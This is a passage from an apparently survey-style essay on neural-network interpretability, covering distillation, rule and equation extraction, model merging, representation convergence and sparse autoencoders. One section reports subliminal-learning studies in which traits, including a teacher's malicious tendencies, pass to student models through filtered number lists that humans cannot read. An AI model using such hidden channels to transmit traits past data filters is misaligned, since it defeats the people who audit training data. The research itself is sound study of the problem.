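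Distillation can lose some of what the teacher learned without lowering the student's benchmark score. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, trained students on only the most likely 0.01% of the teacher's vocabulary at each position, or roughly 15 tokens for the Qwen3 models. These students did as well on a broad knowledge test as students trained on all the probabilities, but they disagreed more with the teacher's full distribution. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls distillation a "lossy projection", meaning that it constrains only what the training and the tests measure. According to Wang, students can lose well-judged confidence, resistance to adversarial inputs, the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, and rare cases, all without a drop in their main score. Wang cites tests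 of distilled code models in which the usual accuracy measure missed up to 62% of behavioural discrepancies. Benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence of completeness, which concerns rare behaviour.

Much of what distillation loses is probably factual knowledge. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a student with 1.5 billion weights can hold about 3 billion bits of fact, while a teacher with 671 billion weights could hold over 400 times as much. Unless the teacher uses only a tiny fraction of its capacity, most of its facts can't have moved to the student, and reasoning benchmarks would not show this loss.

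Like the compressed networks in the last section, these students are compact but no easier to read. Training constrains only the student's outputs, so nothing pushes its individual weights or neurons towards meanings a person could name.

### Students made of rules

Researchers have tried to extract readable rules from neural networks since the early 1990s. Some methods, like Towell and Shavlik's, derive rules from the network's weights. Others treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its outputs, which is distillation with a readable model as the student.

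Rules fitted to examples may fail on new ones, so in the mid-1990s Sebastian Thrun developed validity interval analysis, which tries to prove that a rule holds over whole ranges of values. For example, the unit from the first section fires when x1 + x2 + x3 exceeds 1.5. To test the rule "if x1 and x2 are on, the unit fires", the method sets x1 and x2 to 1, lets x3 be anything from 0 to 1, and assumes that the unit does not fire. The sum would then be at most 1.5, so x3 would have to be −0.5 or less, which is outside its range. This contradiction proves the rule for every value of x3 in the range. In a network with several layers, the method passes such ranges forwards and backwards, narrowing them until one is empty, which proves the rule, or none shrinks further, which leaves it undecided. Rules often remain undecided in large networks, because the method ignores how activations within a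 layer depend on each other and so leaves the ranges too wide.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, returned to "M of N" rules, the form that Towell and Shavlik used, and searched for them in every layer of deeper networks. For each neuron they choose a cut-off that turns its activation into an on-off value, and they do the same for the neurons that feed it. They then rank these inputs by the size of their weights. For every N, they take the N inputs with the largest weights and try every possible M. This reduces an exponential number of candidate rules to roughly the square of the number of inputs. The winning rule has the lowest value of

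L(R) = E(R) + β C(R)

where E is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the neuron disagree, and C measures the length of the rule when someone writes out all its combinations. A larger β favours simpler rules. For one neuron in a network that classifies clothing, increasing β reduced the best rule from 5 of 13 inputs to 3 of 4 and then to a single input, while the error grew about fivefold.

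The results varied greatly between layers. In three image classifiers, short rules reproduced the output layer with 98.7% to 99.9% accuracy, and rules that used as few as 3 of 128 units often exceeded 99%. In the inner layers, the search often found no rule that was both accurate and simple, and for some neurons no rule of any length was accurate. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that many inputs each matter too little to appear in a rule but have a large effect together. In a network whose first three layers had learned to compress images without labels, the third layer was easier to describe than in the other networks, but the output layer had no accurate rules.

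Their search is a heuristic, so better rules may exist. But the test was lenient, because each rule received the network's true activations as inputs. If each layer's rules instead took their inputs from the previous layer's rules, errors would accumulate. A rule about 3 of 128 units also does not explain what those units represent.

### Students made of decisions

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained a decision tree to imitate a network that classifies images of digits, instead of trying to explain the network's hidden units. At each branching point, the tree takes a weighted sum of the image's pixels, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability of taking the right branch. After eight decisions, the image reaches a leaf, which holds a fixed probability for each digit. Gradient descent can train the whole tree at once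 because the decisions are probabilities rather than yes-or-no tests.

The network classified 99.21% of handwritten digits correctly. A tree trained on the right answers got at most 94.45%, and a tree trained on a mixture of the right answers and the network's predictions got 96.76%. Distillation closed about half of the gap, but the distilled tree still made four times as many errors as the network. On a set of printed letters described by simple measurements, distillation raised the tree's score from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the group of networks used as teachers scored 95.9%.

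Explaining one decision takes eight sets of weights, which a person can view as pictures. One set low in the tree detects the two strokes that would turn a 3 into an 8. In a tree trained on the game Connect Four, the first branching point separated games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre, so a person can learn something about the game from the tree. But a complete digit tree has 255 branching points with 784 weights each, or about 200,000 weights, so following one decision is much easier than reading the whole tree. Frosst and Hinton could make the tree slightly more accurate by averaging over all the leaves, but an explanation would then have to include every branching point.

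Finding a good tree may be easier when the search uses the network's internal activations. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that converts a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than any known method that learns from data or from the network's answers alone. The algorithm assumes that the activations represent the tree's intermediate steps in a simple way. When that holds, the worst-case hardness results that Zhou cites are less of an obstacle, though they remain one when no small tree can express what the network computes.

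### Students made of equations

Equations are the most compact readable form that a network can be distilled into. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) recovered several from graph networks trained to predict how particles accelerate. In such a network, one function takes two particles and produces a message, which is a list of numbers. The network adds up the messages that each particle receives, and a second function turns the total into an acceleration. In Newton's physics, the message would be the force between two particles and the total would be the net force.

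Cranmer and colleagues then applied symbolic regression to each function separately. A genetic algorithm combines operations such as addition, division and powers into candidate formulas, keeps the ones that fit well and recombines them. From the resulting formulas, they chose the one with the largest drop in error relative to its added complexity. Splitting the network makes the search feasible. If each of two functions has a billion candidate formulas, searching for them separately means considering two billion formulas instead of 10^18 combinations.

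For particles that attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r², one number in the message came out as

(0.021 Δx − 0.077 Δy) · m₂ / r³

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles along two axes, r is the total distance and m₂ is a mass. Since Δx/r only gives a direction, this is the inverse-square law seen from one angle. The method also recovered the laws for springs and for a force that switches off at short range.

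The method worked only when the network's messages were compact. With 100 numbers per message and no constraint, the true forces accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the messages. When Cranmer and colleagues limited each message to two or three numbers, matching the dimensions of the space, this rose to about 95% or more. Penalizing the network for every non-zero number worked as well for springs and gravity-like forces but failed for electric charges.

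They also applied the method to a problem with no known answer: predicting the density of a clump of dark matter from the clumps around it. The formula they extracted has seven constants and an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand. To test how well the method generalised, they left out the densest fifth of the clumps and repeated the procedure, which produced a formula of the same form with the following average errors.

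| | Clumps used in training | Denser clumps left out |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula predicts the unfamiliar clumps better than the network it came from. This helps astronomers, but it also means that the formula does not describe the network. It misses something that made the network more accurate on familiar clumps and less accurate on unfamiliar ones. Cranmer and colleagues also refitted the constants to the data after extracting the formula, so the final version is partly a new model of dark matter.

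More recent work builds the readable form into the network before training. In 2024, Liu and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which have an adjustable curve on each connection. After training, a person can replace a curve with a familiar function such as a sine or a square. This can give a closed formula for the whole network when the task has a short one. Petersen and colleagues train networks whose units become logic gates such as AND and OR. Their 2024 classifier for small photographs is an exact logical expression, but its 61 million gates make it as hard for a person to read as a list of weights. These methods remove the translation step for new networks but do little to make existing networks readable.

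### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even if a network's knowledge is defined as its mapping from inputs to outputs, reading the outputs does not always show what a student will learn from them. Cloud and colleagues described an example, called subliminal learning, in a 2025 paper that later appeared in *Nature*. They gave a teacher a liking for owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers. A student trained on the remaining replies tended to answer "owl" when asked for its favourite animal. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes a second experiment, in which the teacher gave malicious answers. Its students became more likely to give dangerous answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.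 Cloud told the magazine that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones went with a trait.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights, and concluded that it was a by-product of low-rank fine-tuning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this and infer that the cause is any pressure towards simple solutions. They trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats. A student with the smallest type of low-rank correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained on all its weights. But penalising large changes to the weights also strengthened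 the effect, as did adding more lists. Their explanation fits better, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also produced the effect in a small model while training all its weights.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. They proved that, under certain conditions, training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs on any data makes it more like the teacher overall if the two had the same starting weights. Tang and colleagues found that shared starting weights help a great deal but are not essential. In their Pythia models, 97% of students that shared a base model with the teacher favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did so, by a median of 0.8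 points.

A teacher network can also pass skills to a student through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to ordinary requests, after removing any that mentioned counting or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In a harder test, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small network with 420 random weights, and the student trained on lists of words and ordinary answers that contained no digits. When the training data included the teacher's probabilities, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the small network's outputs, compared with 27% for the best linear formula. When it included only the words the teacher chose, the student learned the answer format but nothing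 about the values.

So the outputs contain the information, but a person reading them can't tell what it is. In some cases a simple count would show that something is there. Tang and colleagues generated new lists that kept only how often the biased teacher used each number, and in Pythia these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the effect. But a reader couldn't connect a surplus of certain numbers to owls without knowing how the student's weights will respond to it. Like the 26-byte correction in the last section, the message is short and meaningful only relative to a particular model. A list of everything a model has written is therefore not a readable description of what it would pass on.

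Looking inside the model has worked better. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the teacher's activations with and without the instruction to love an animal, which gave a single direction in the space of activations. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students hardly picked up the trait. Students that did pick it up had developed a closely matching direction of their own. This also explains why the effect is weak between unrelated models, which represent the same animal by different directions. In the random-network task, however, the best single direction Dubiński and colleagues found did as well as the student on familiar inputs but explained only 11% of the variation on unfamiliar ones, compared with 29% for the student.

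### Copying the outputs and describing the computation

A successful student shows that a model of its size can produce nearly the same outputs as the teacher, which puts an upper limit on how long a description of the teacher's behaviour needs to be. An account of the student does not necessarily explain the teacher, because the two can reach those outputs differently. Frosst and Hinton say that their tree "works in a completely different way" from the network. Two models can work differently even when their outputs match exactly, as with the unit in the first section that stores eight answers and the rule that counts its inputs.

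The same problem arises when both models are transformers. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with DistilGPT2, a student with six. Both models had to continue sequences such as 1, 2, 3 when other words separated the numbers. Haskins and Adams switched off one component at a time and worked out the function of each one whose removal reduced the model's preference for the right number by at least a fifth. An attention head in the teacher that tracked repeated kinds of items had no counterpart in the student. Elsewhere the student had merged several functions into one component, and it relied more heavily on fewer components. They found similar changes in two other pairs of models, one of them with billions of weights. An engineer who studied the student to understand the teacher would therefore miss some of the teacher's components and expect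 others that it lacks.

Differences like these can stay hidden until the inputs change. Odense and d'Avila Garcez replaced the output layer of a digit classifier with their rules, which matched the original network on more than 98% of ordinary digits. They then tried 1,000 images altered to fool the original network. The network got all of them wrong and the version with rules got 376 right, so the rules failed to predict the network's output on at least 376 of the altered images.

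A student can also be trained to copy how the teacher computes its outputs. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a loss term that trains the student's internal components to behave like the corresponding ones in the teacher, and the resulting students outperform those trained on outputs alone. Someone must first identify which of the teacher's components produce the relevant behavior and which of the student's should match them, so the method requires a partial description of the teacher's computation, which output matching alone does not provide.

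## Whether networks that learned the same thing share a standard form

Premise 3 is that networks that learned the same thing can take one form. This could mean that their weights are the same apart from the order of their neurons, that their representations have the same geometry, so that both networks place the same inputs close together, or that they carry out the same algorithm. Matching weights would guarantee the other two, but networks can share a geometry and still use different algorithms. The evidence best supports a shared geometry, though only a rough one. Weights match only under special conditions, and algorithms match for some tasks and networks but not for others.

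### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Many differences between two sets of weights have no effect on what the networks compute. A common type of neuron, called a ReLU, passes on a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Two such neurons are enough to compute f(x) = x:

relu(x) − relu(−x)

A network can compute f(x) = x with two ReLU neurons that have input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1). For x = 3 the neurons output 3 and 0, and the network subtracts the second from the first to get 3. For x = −3 they output 0 and 3, which gives −3. Swapping the neurons changes both lists of weights to (−1, 1), but the network still computes f(x) = x. Averaging the two versions weight by weight makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

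The same swap works in any layer. If W₁ and b hold a layer's input weights and thresholds, W₂ holds the weights that read its outputs, and P is a matrix that reorders its neurons, then PW₁, Pb and W₂Pᵀ compute the same function. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! (about 10^1166) such orderings. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives 10^3498 for a network with three layers of this size.

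ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by 3 triples its output, and dividing its output weight by 3 cancels the change. Rescaling one neuron of the example this way gives input weights (3, −1) and output weights (1/3, −1). The average of this network and the original has input weights (2, −1) and output weights (2/3, −1), so it returns 4x/3 instead of x for positive x.

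For exact copies, scaling every neuron's input weights to the same length and then sorting the neurons by their first weight removes both kinds of difference. This convention is fragile for networks trained separately, because a tiny change can swap the order of two neurons with first weights of 0.50 and 0.51. Researchers therefore usually match one network's neurons to another's instead.

Some networks compute the same function without being reordered or rescaled copies of each other. For example, relu(x) − relu(−x) and relu(x + 1) − relu(−x − 1) − 1 both equal x, but reordering and rescaling can't turn the first into the second because the first's added constants are all zero. Averaging their weights and constants gives relu(x + 0.5) − relu(−x − 0.5) − 0.5, which also equals x. Successful averaging is therefore weaker evidence for a standard form than it seems, since the average of two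 networks can work perfectly even when their weights don't match in any order.

### Merging networks trained separately

Model merging combines the weights of several trained networks into one network. The usual test looks at every mixture (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B on the straight line between two sets of weights, where λ runs from 0 to 1. The loss L measures a network's error, and the loss barrier is how far it rises along the way:

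barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is zero. Research from 2017 and 2018 showed that curved paths of nearly constant loss connect separately trained networks, but the loss usually rises steeply along the straight line between them. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks found by ordinary training would have no barriers between them if their neurons were put in the right order.

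Ainsworth and colleagues tested this with three ways of choosing the order. The simplest runs both networks on the same data and pairs the neurons whose activations are most alike. The second, weight matching, needs no data. It multiplies each weight in one network by the corresponding weight in the other, adds up the products and looks for the order with the largest total. For the two versions of f(x) = x, the total is −4 before the swap and 4 after it. In a deep network, the order chosen for one layer affects the best order for the next, and finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard. Weight matching therefore reorders one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until the total stops increasing, which takes seconds to minutes. The third method, which is the slowest, learns the order by training and gives slightly better results.

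On handwritten digits, reordering removed the barrier completely. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it removed the barrier for wide versions of an image classifier called a ResNet, but not for the standard width. Perhaps each neuron in one wide network is more likely to have a close match in the other. On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier by 67%. The remaining barriers don't disprove the conjecture, because nobody can check every order. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a network with good weights that no reordering can connect to an ordinary solution, so the effect depends on which solutions training tends to find.

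Even a successful merge can lose information. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two networks on differently biased parts of CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, and then merged them. On the whole dataset, the merged network had a lower loss than either original but no higher accuracy, and it did worse than running both networks and combining their outputs.

A standard form would also have to work for more than two networks. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that Git Re-Basin aligns each network in a larger group with the average of the others, which may be a useless network before alignment, such as one that always outputs zero. The paper instead proposes merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. Each merge adopts the neuron order of one of its two networks, so the final order depends on which network served as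 the reference, and two laboratories working independently would not arrive at the same order.

### Merging networks with a common ancestor

Merging is much easier when the networks are fine-tuned versions of one base model, meaning that each started from the same trained weights and was then trained further. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the 17th neuron of a layer still has roughly the same function in every version. *Deep Model Merging* (Khan, Nief and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods that rely on this. The simplest is the model soup, a plain average of models fine-tuned with different training settings. Wortsman and colleagues used it in 2022 to set a record on ImageNet.

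Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors, which isolate what fine-tuning changed:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

Adding a task vector to the base model gives it the skill, adding several gives it several skills, and subtracting one weakens the skill. Suppose two of the base model's weights are (2.0, 5.0). Fine-tuning on French changes them to (2.3, 5.0), and fine-tuning on chemistry instead changes them to (2.0, 4.6). Adding both task vectors to the base gives (2.3, 4.6). If French raised a weight by 0.3 and chemistry lowered it by 0.3, the changes would cancel and both skills might suffer.

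Several methods reduce this interference. TIES-merging drops redundant changes, chooses a direction for each weight, and combines only the changes that agree with it. DARE discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. According to Khan and colleagues, it can sometimes discard 90% to 99% of the changes without losing the fine-tuned performance. This fits the evidence for premise 1, since it seems the useful part of fine-tuning can be described with far fewer numbers than the model has weights.

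Models fine-tuned from a common base are not always linearly connected, as Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 (cited by Ainsworth and colleagues). Models trained independently can also be combined. ZipIt does this by merging only the parts whose activations are strongly correlated and keeping the rest separate. Optimal transport methods match each neuron to a weighted mixture of neurons in the other network rather than to a single neuron. Imfeld and colleagues extended this approach to transformers, including pairs with different architectures. But the more a merged network relies on mixtures or separate parts, the less it supports the idea that the original networks shared one form.

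In practice, a shared base model serves as a standard form. Models trained from the same base keep its neuron order and scale, so developers can compare, add and subtract them weight by weight. But a task vector, the change in weights from fine-tuning, is only meaningful relative to its base, so a developer can't apply it to another company's model. Subliminal learning, in which a trait passes to a student model through unrelated data, similarly depends on shared starting weights. Merging therefore supports a standard form by convention within a family of models, but gives little reason to expect one across families.

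### Shared directions in weight space

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that networks with the same architecture end up using the same few directions in weight space, largely regardless of their training data and starting weights. They analysed more than 1,200 models, one architecture at a time. For each layer, they stacked the weights of all the models, subtracted the average, and found the directions along which the weights varied most. They then rebuilt each model as the average plus its own mixture of those directions. For about 500 vision transformers, which process images, they used 16 directions per layer.

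| Models rebuilt from shared directions | Original accuracy | Rebuilt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, familiar setting | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Five vision transformers left out of the analysis | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| Nine ResNet-50s trained from scratch, on unfamiliar tasks | 81.0% | 77.9% |

Most of the models provide little evidence about networks trained separately. The 500 language-model adapters are all corrections to the same model, Mistral-7B, and the 50 LLaMA models are fine-tuned. The vision transformers came unfiltered from a public website, and many probably derive from a few popular base models. Kaushik and colleagues' theory also best fits models fine-tuned from shared weights, and they present it as motivation rather than proof.

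The nine ResNets are a fairer test, and losing only three percentage points is impressive. By the researchers' own measure, though, nine was too few to identify the shared directions reliably. The result is also less surprising the more directions are used, because a large enough set could rebuild any network. If the claim holds, networks of one architecture can be built from a common set of directions. Their weights would still differ, nobody has named the directions, and Kaushik and colleagues know of no way to compare the directions of different architectures.

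### Whether representations converge

Two networks with entirely different weights can still agree about which inputs are similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a common representation of the world, even if one learns from images and the other from text. Their main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each image into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each item, the researchers found its ten nearest neighbours among the images and its ten nearest among the captions, and counted how many were the same:

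agreement = (1/n) Σ |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

Here n is the number of items, k is the number of neighbours, and each N is the set of item i's neighbours. The score is 1 if the neighbours are identical and about 0.01 by chance. Better language models agreed more with vision models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more images. For one pair of models, agreement was 0.135 with 1,024 items, so only one or two of the ten neighbours matched. With 15 million items it fell to 0.008. A car's nearest neighbour in a small collection may be the only other car. In a large collection, it is a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption naming the same make for the language model. Ten neighbours out of 15 million is a stricter test than ten out of 1,024, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between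 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When they compared the nearest 1% of items instead, agreement between images and text stayed stable as the collection grew. The models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some of the apparent convergence is a statistical artefact. Larger models use more numbers to represent each input, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so larger models have more chances to score well. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, measured the similarity that remained by chance, and rescaled the real scores so that only those above nearly all the shuffled scores counted. After this correction,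 the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the overall arrangement of all items, but stayed near 0.85 for one that compares each item's nearest neighbours.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. The study joined all the items in each model's space with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two models shared. This count measures structure across the whole collection, and it also rose with model size after correction for chance. Agreement fell when distances had to match as well as links and neighbours. At one setting, where a shared neighbour counted as only 0.39 of a match if its distance differed by 10%, the neighbour score dropped to 39%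 of its original value. At a setting ten times stricter, it dropped below 6%. So different models group items in fairly similar ways, but the exact distances between items match much less well.

Researchers also dispute whether better models still agree more. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this to poor captions. Across the language models tested, the correlation between scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model had shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. With good captions, agreement between vision and language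 models rose to just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items at a time, so their results concern the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept and leave the objection about fine detail unanswered.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that representations learned from two kinds of data coincide up to a rotation if both kinds depict the same world and the training pairs in both relate the same states of it. Real captions leave out much of what an image contains, which may be why the match is only partial in practice. A rotation preserves every distance between representations but changes nearly every individual number in them. Even if the match were perfect up to a rotation, people would still need a way to choose which directions to name, which is the problem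 that sparse autoencoders address.

A shared geometry also doesn't settle what the representations mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an older philosophical difficulty, the disjunction problem. If a signal appears for horses and for cows seen in the dark, it could mean "horse", with some errors, or "horse or dimly lit cow", with none. Correlations alone can't show which meaning is correct, even if two networks share the signal.

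### Translation without a dictionary

If two models arrange texts in nearly the same way, it should be possible to translate between them without any examples of matching texts, much as someone could match two unlabelled maps of the same islands by their shapes. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise passages. Its method, vec2vec, used a million embeddings from each of two models, made from different texts, and learned to convert both kinds into a common space and back out. A second network was trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator was trained to make them indistinguishable. Further penalties encouraged the translator to recover the original after translating there and back, and to keep similar texts similar.

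To test the translator, Jha and colleagues translated an embedding from one model and looked for the closest match among 8,192 embeddings from the other. Across 20 combinations of source and target models, the closest match came from the same text 82% to 100% of the time. Six combinations were easy because the models were built on the same type of pretrained network and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. In the other 14, untranslated embeddings matched about 0% of the time, so the translator's success there shows that it had found structure the models share.

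The method worked less well on text unlike its training data, which came from Wikipedia and search queries. On medical records, its accuracy for those 14 combinations ranged from 1% to 60%. For translations to and from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

This is the strongest evidence that separately trained models share a geometry, but it covers only models trained for the same kind of task. The common space is no more readable than the embeddings, because its coordinates have no names and the translator is a neural network. Embeddings are a model's final output, so they reveal little about the steps that produced them.

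### One sum, two algorithms

Networks trained on modular addition show that those steps can differ even when the task and the geometry are the same. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. It places the numbers around a circle, so that each number a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. It then multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs to get the position of their sum:

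cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar formula gives the sine. For each circle, the network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. It adds up the scores from several circles with different spacings, which makes the right answer stand out. The spacings vary between training runs, so even two networks with this algorithm need different constants in their descriptions.

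Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas named this method the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), and found that some networks use another, the pizza algorithm. It also places the numbers on circles, but it starts from the point halfway between the two inputs. To add 9 and 5 on a clock face, where each hour is 30 degrees, the clock algorithm adds their angles, 270 and 150 degrees, to get 420, which is the same as 60, or 2 o'clock. The halfway point lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and doubling that also gives 420. All pairs of hours that add up to 2 o'clock have their halfway points on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line, or slice of the pizza, the point is on.

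Unlike the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm works poorly on a circle where the two inputs are nearly opposite. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 12 and 6, although the two sums differ. The signal from a circle therefore fades as the inputs approach opposite positions, by a factor of |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, and the network has to use its other circles. Zhong and colleagues found that a transformer with ordinary attention learned the clock, while one whose attention gave both inputs equal weight learned the pizza. Some networks used both at once.

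These results create a conflict between two tests from the first section, that a description be standard and that it be faithful. The formula (a + b) mod p, where p is the number of hours on the clock, is a standard description of all these networks, but it isn't faithful because it leaves out how they add. A faithful description has to say whether the network uses the clock, the pizza or both, so it isn't the same for every network that learned to add. Premise 3 holds for faithful descriptions only if "learned the same thing" means "learned the same algorithm".

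### Deciding whether two networks share an algorithm

Nanda and Zhong had to understand their networks in detail before comparing them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, offers a test that doesn't require knowing either algorithm. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. In practice, Sun and Toneva create variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where "closer" means a linear formula converts one set into the other more accurately.

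Each round makes this comparison once for each network. If both networks use the same algorithm, a network should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which averages to once per round. If the algorithms differ, it should be closer to its own variant every time, which is twice per round. The final score, called congruity, is 1 − |s − 1|, where s is the average number of times per round that a network is closer to its own variant. Congruity is 1 when the networks can't be told apart and 0 when they always can.

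Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count. They turned each program into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The test also distinguished the sorting programs from one another, so how similar two algorithms must be to count as the same remains partly a choice.

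Sun and Toneva then tested language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes do this one way and Pythia models of many sizes do it another way. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Someone who understands how a small Pythia model does this task may therefore also understand one with well over ten times as many weights, which is encouraging for premise 3. But two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why. The test also requires knowing in advance which parts of each network matter for the task, and it covers only one task at a time.

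A single network may have more than one correct description. Sun and Toneva cite 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues, who found that one algorithm can match several sets of components in a network, and one set of components can match several algorithms. Two researchers could therefore describe the same network differently without either making a mistake, unless they had agreed on a rule for choosing between descriptions.

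## Features extracted with sparse autoencoders

Premise 4 is that the standard form divides into parts that people can name and that the network uses in its computation. Single neurons often mix several meanings, so researchers have looked for other parts. Since 2023, their most popular tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of items from a large learned dictionary. Many of these items are easy to name, but it is much less certain that they are the parts the model uses.

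### Three features in two activations

The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, explains mixed neurons by supposing that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Suppose a layer has only two activations but has to represent three features: whether a text is in French, whether it is computer code, and whether it mentions a date. The layer can give each feature a direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

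French = (1, 0), code = (−0.5, 0.87), date = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by the corresponding numbers in that feature's direction, adding the products, and setting a negative total to zero. For a text that is only French, the activations are (1, 0). The totals are 1 for French and −0.5 each for code and dates, so the later layer reads French at full strength and the other two as absent. This works equally well for a text that is only code or only dates.

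A program with French comments has both features, so its activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the later layer reads French and code at only half strength. When all three features are present, their directions cancel out and the activations are (0, 0), just as they are when no feature is present. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together, which is true of most specific features of text. A layer with thousands of activations has room for far more directions that barely interfere with each other.

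Neither activation means anything by itself here. The first is 1 for French and −0.5 for both code and dates, and the second is positive for code and negative for dates. If real networks work like this, the readable units are directions rather than neurons. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes superposition only as a "hypothesised cause" of mixed neurons. The next section covers the claim that researchers misread the evidence for it.

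### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody knows a real model's directions in advance, so researchers record its activations on millions or billions of tokens and train a sparse autoencoder to find them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two steps as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

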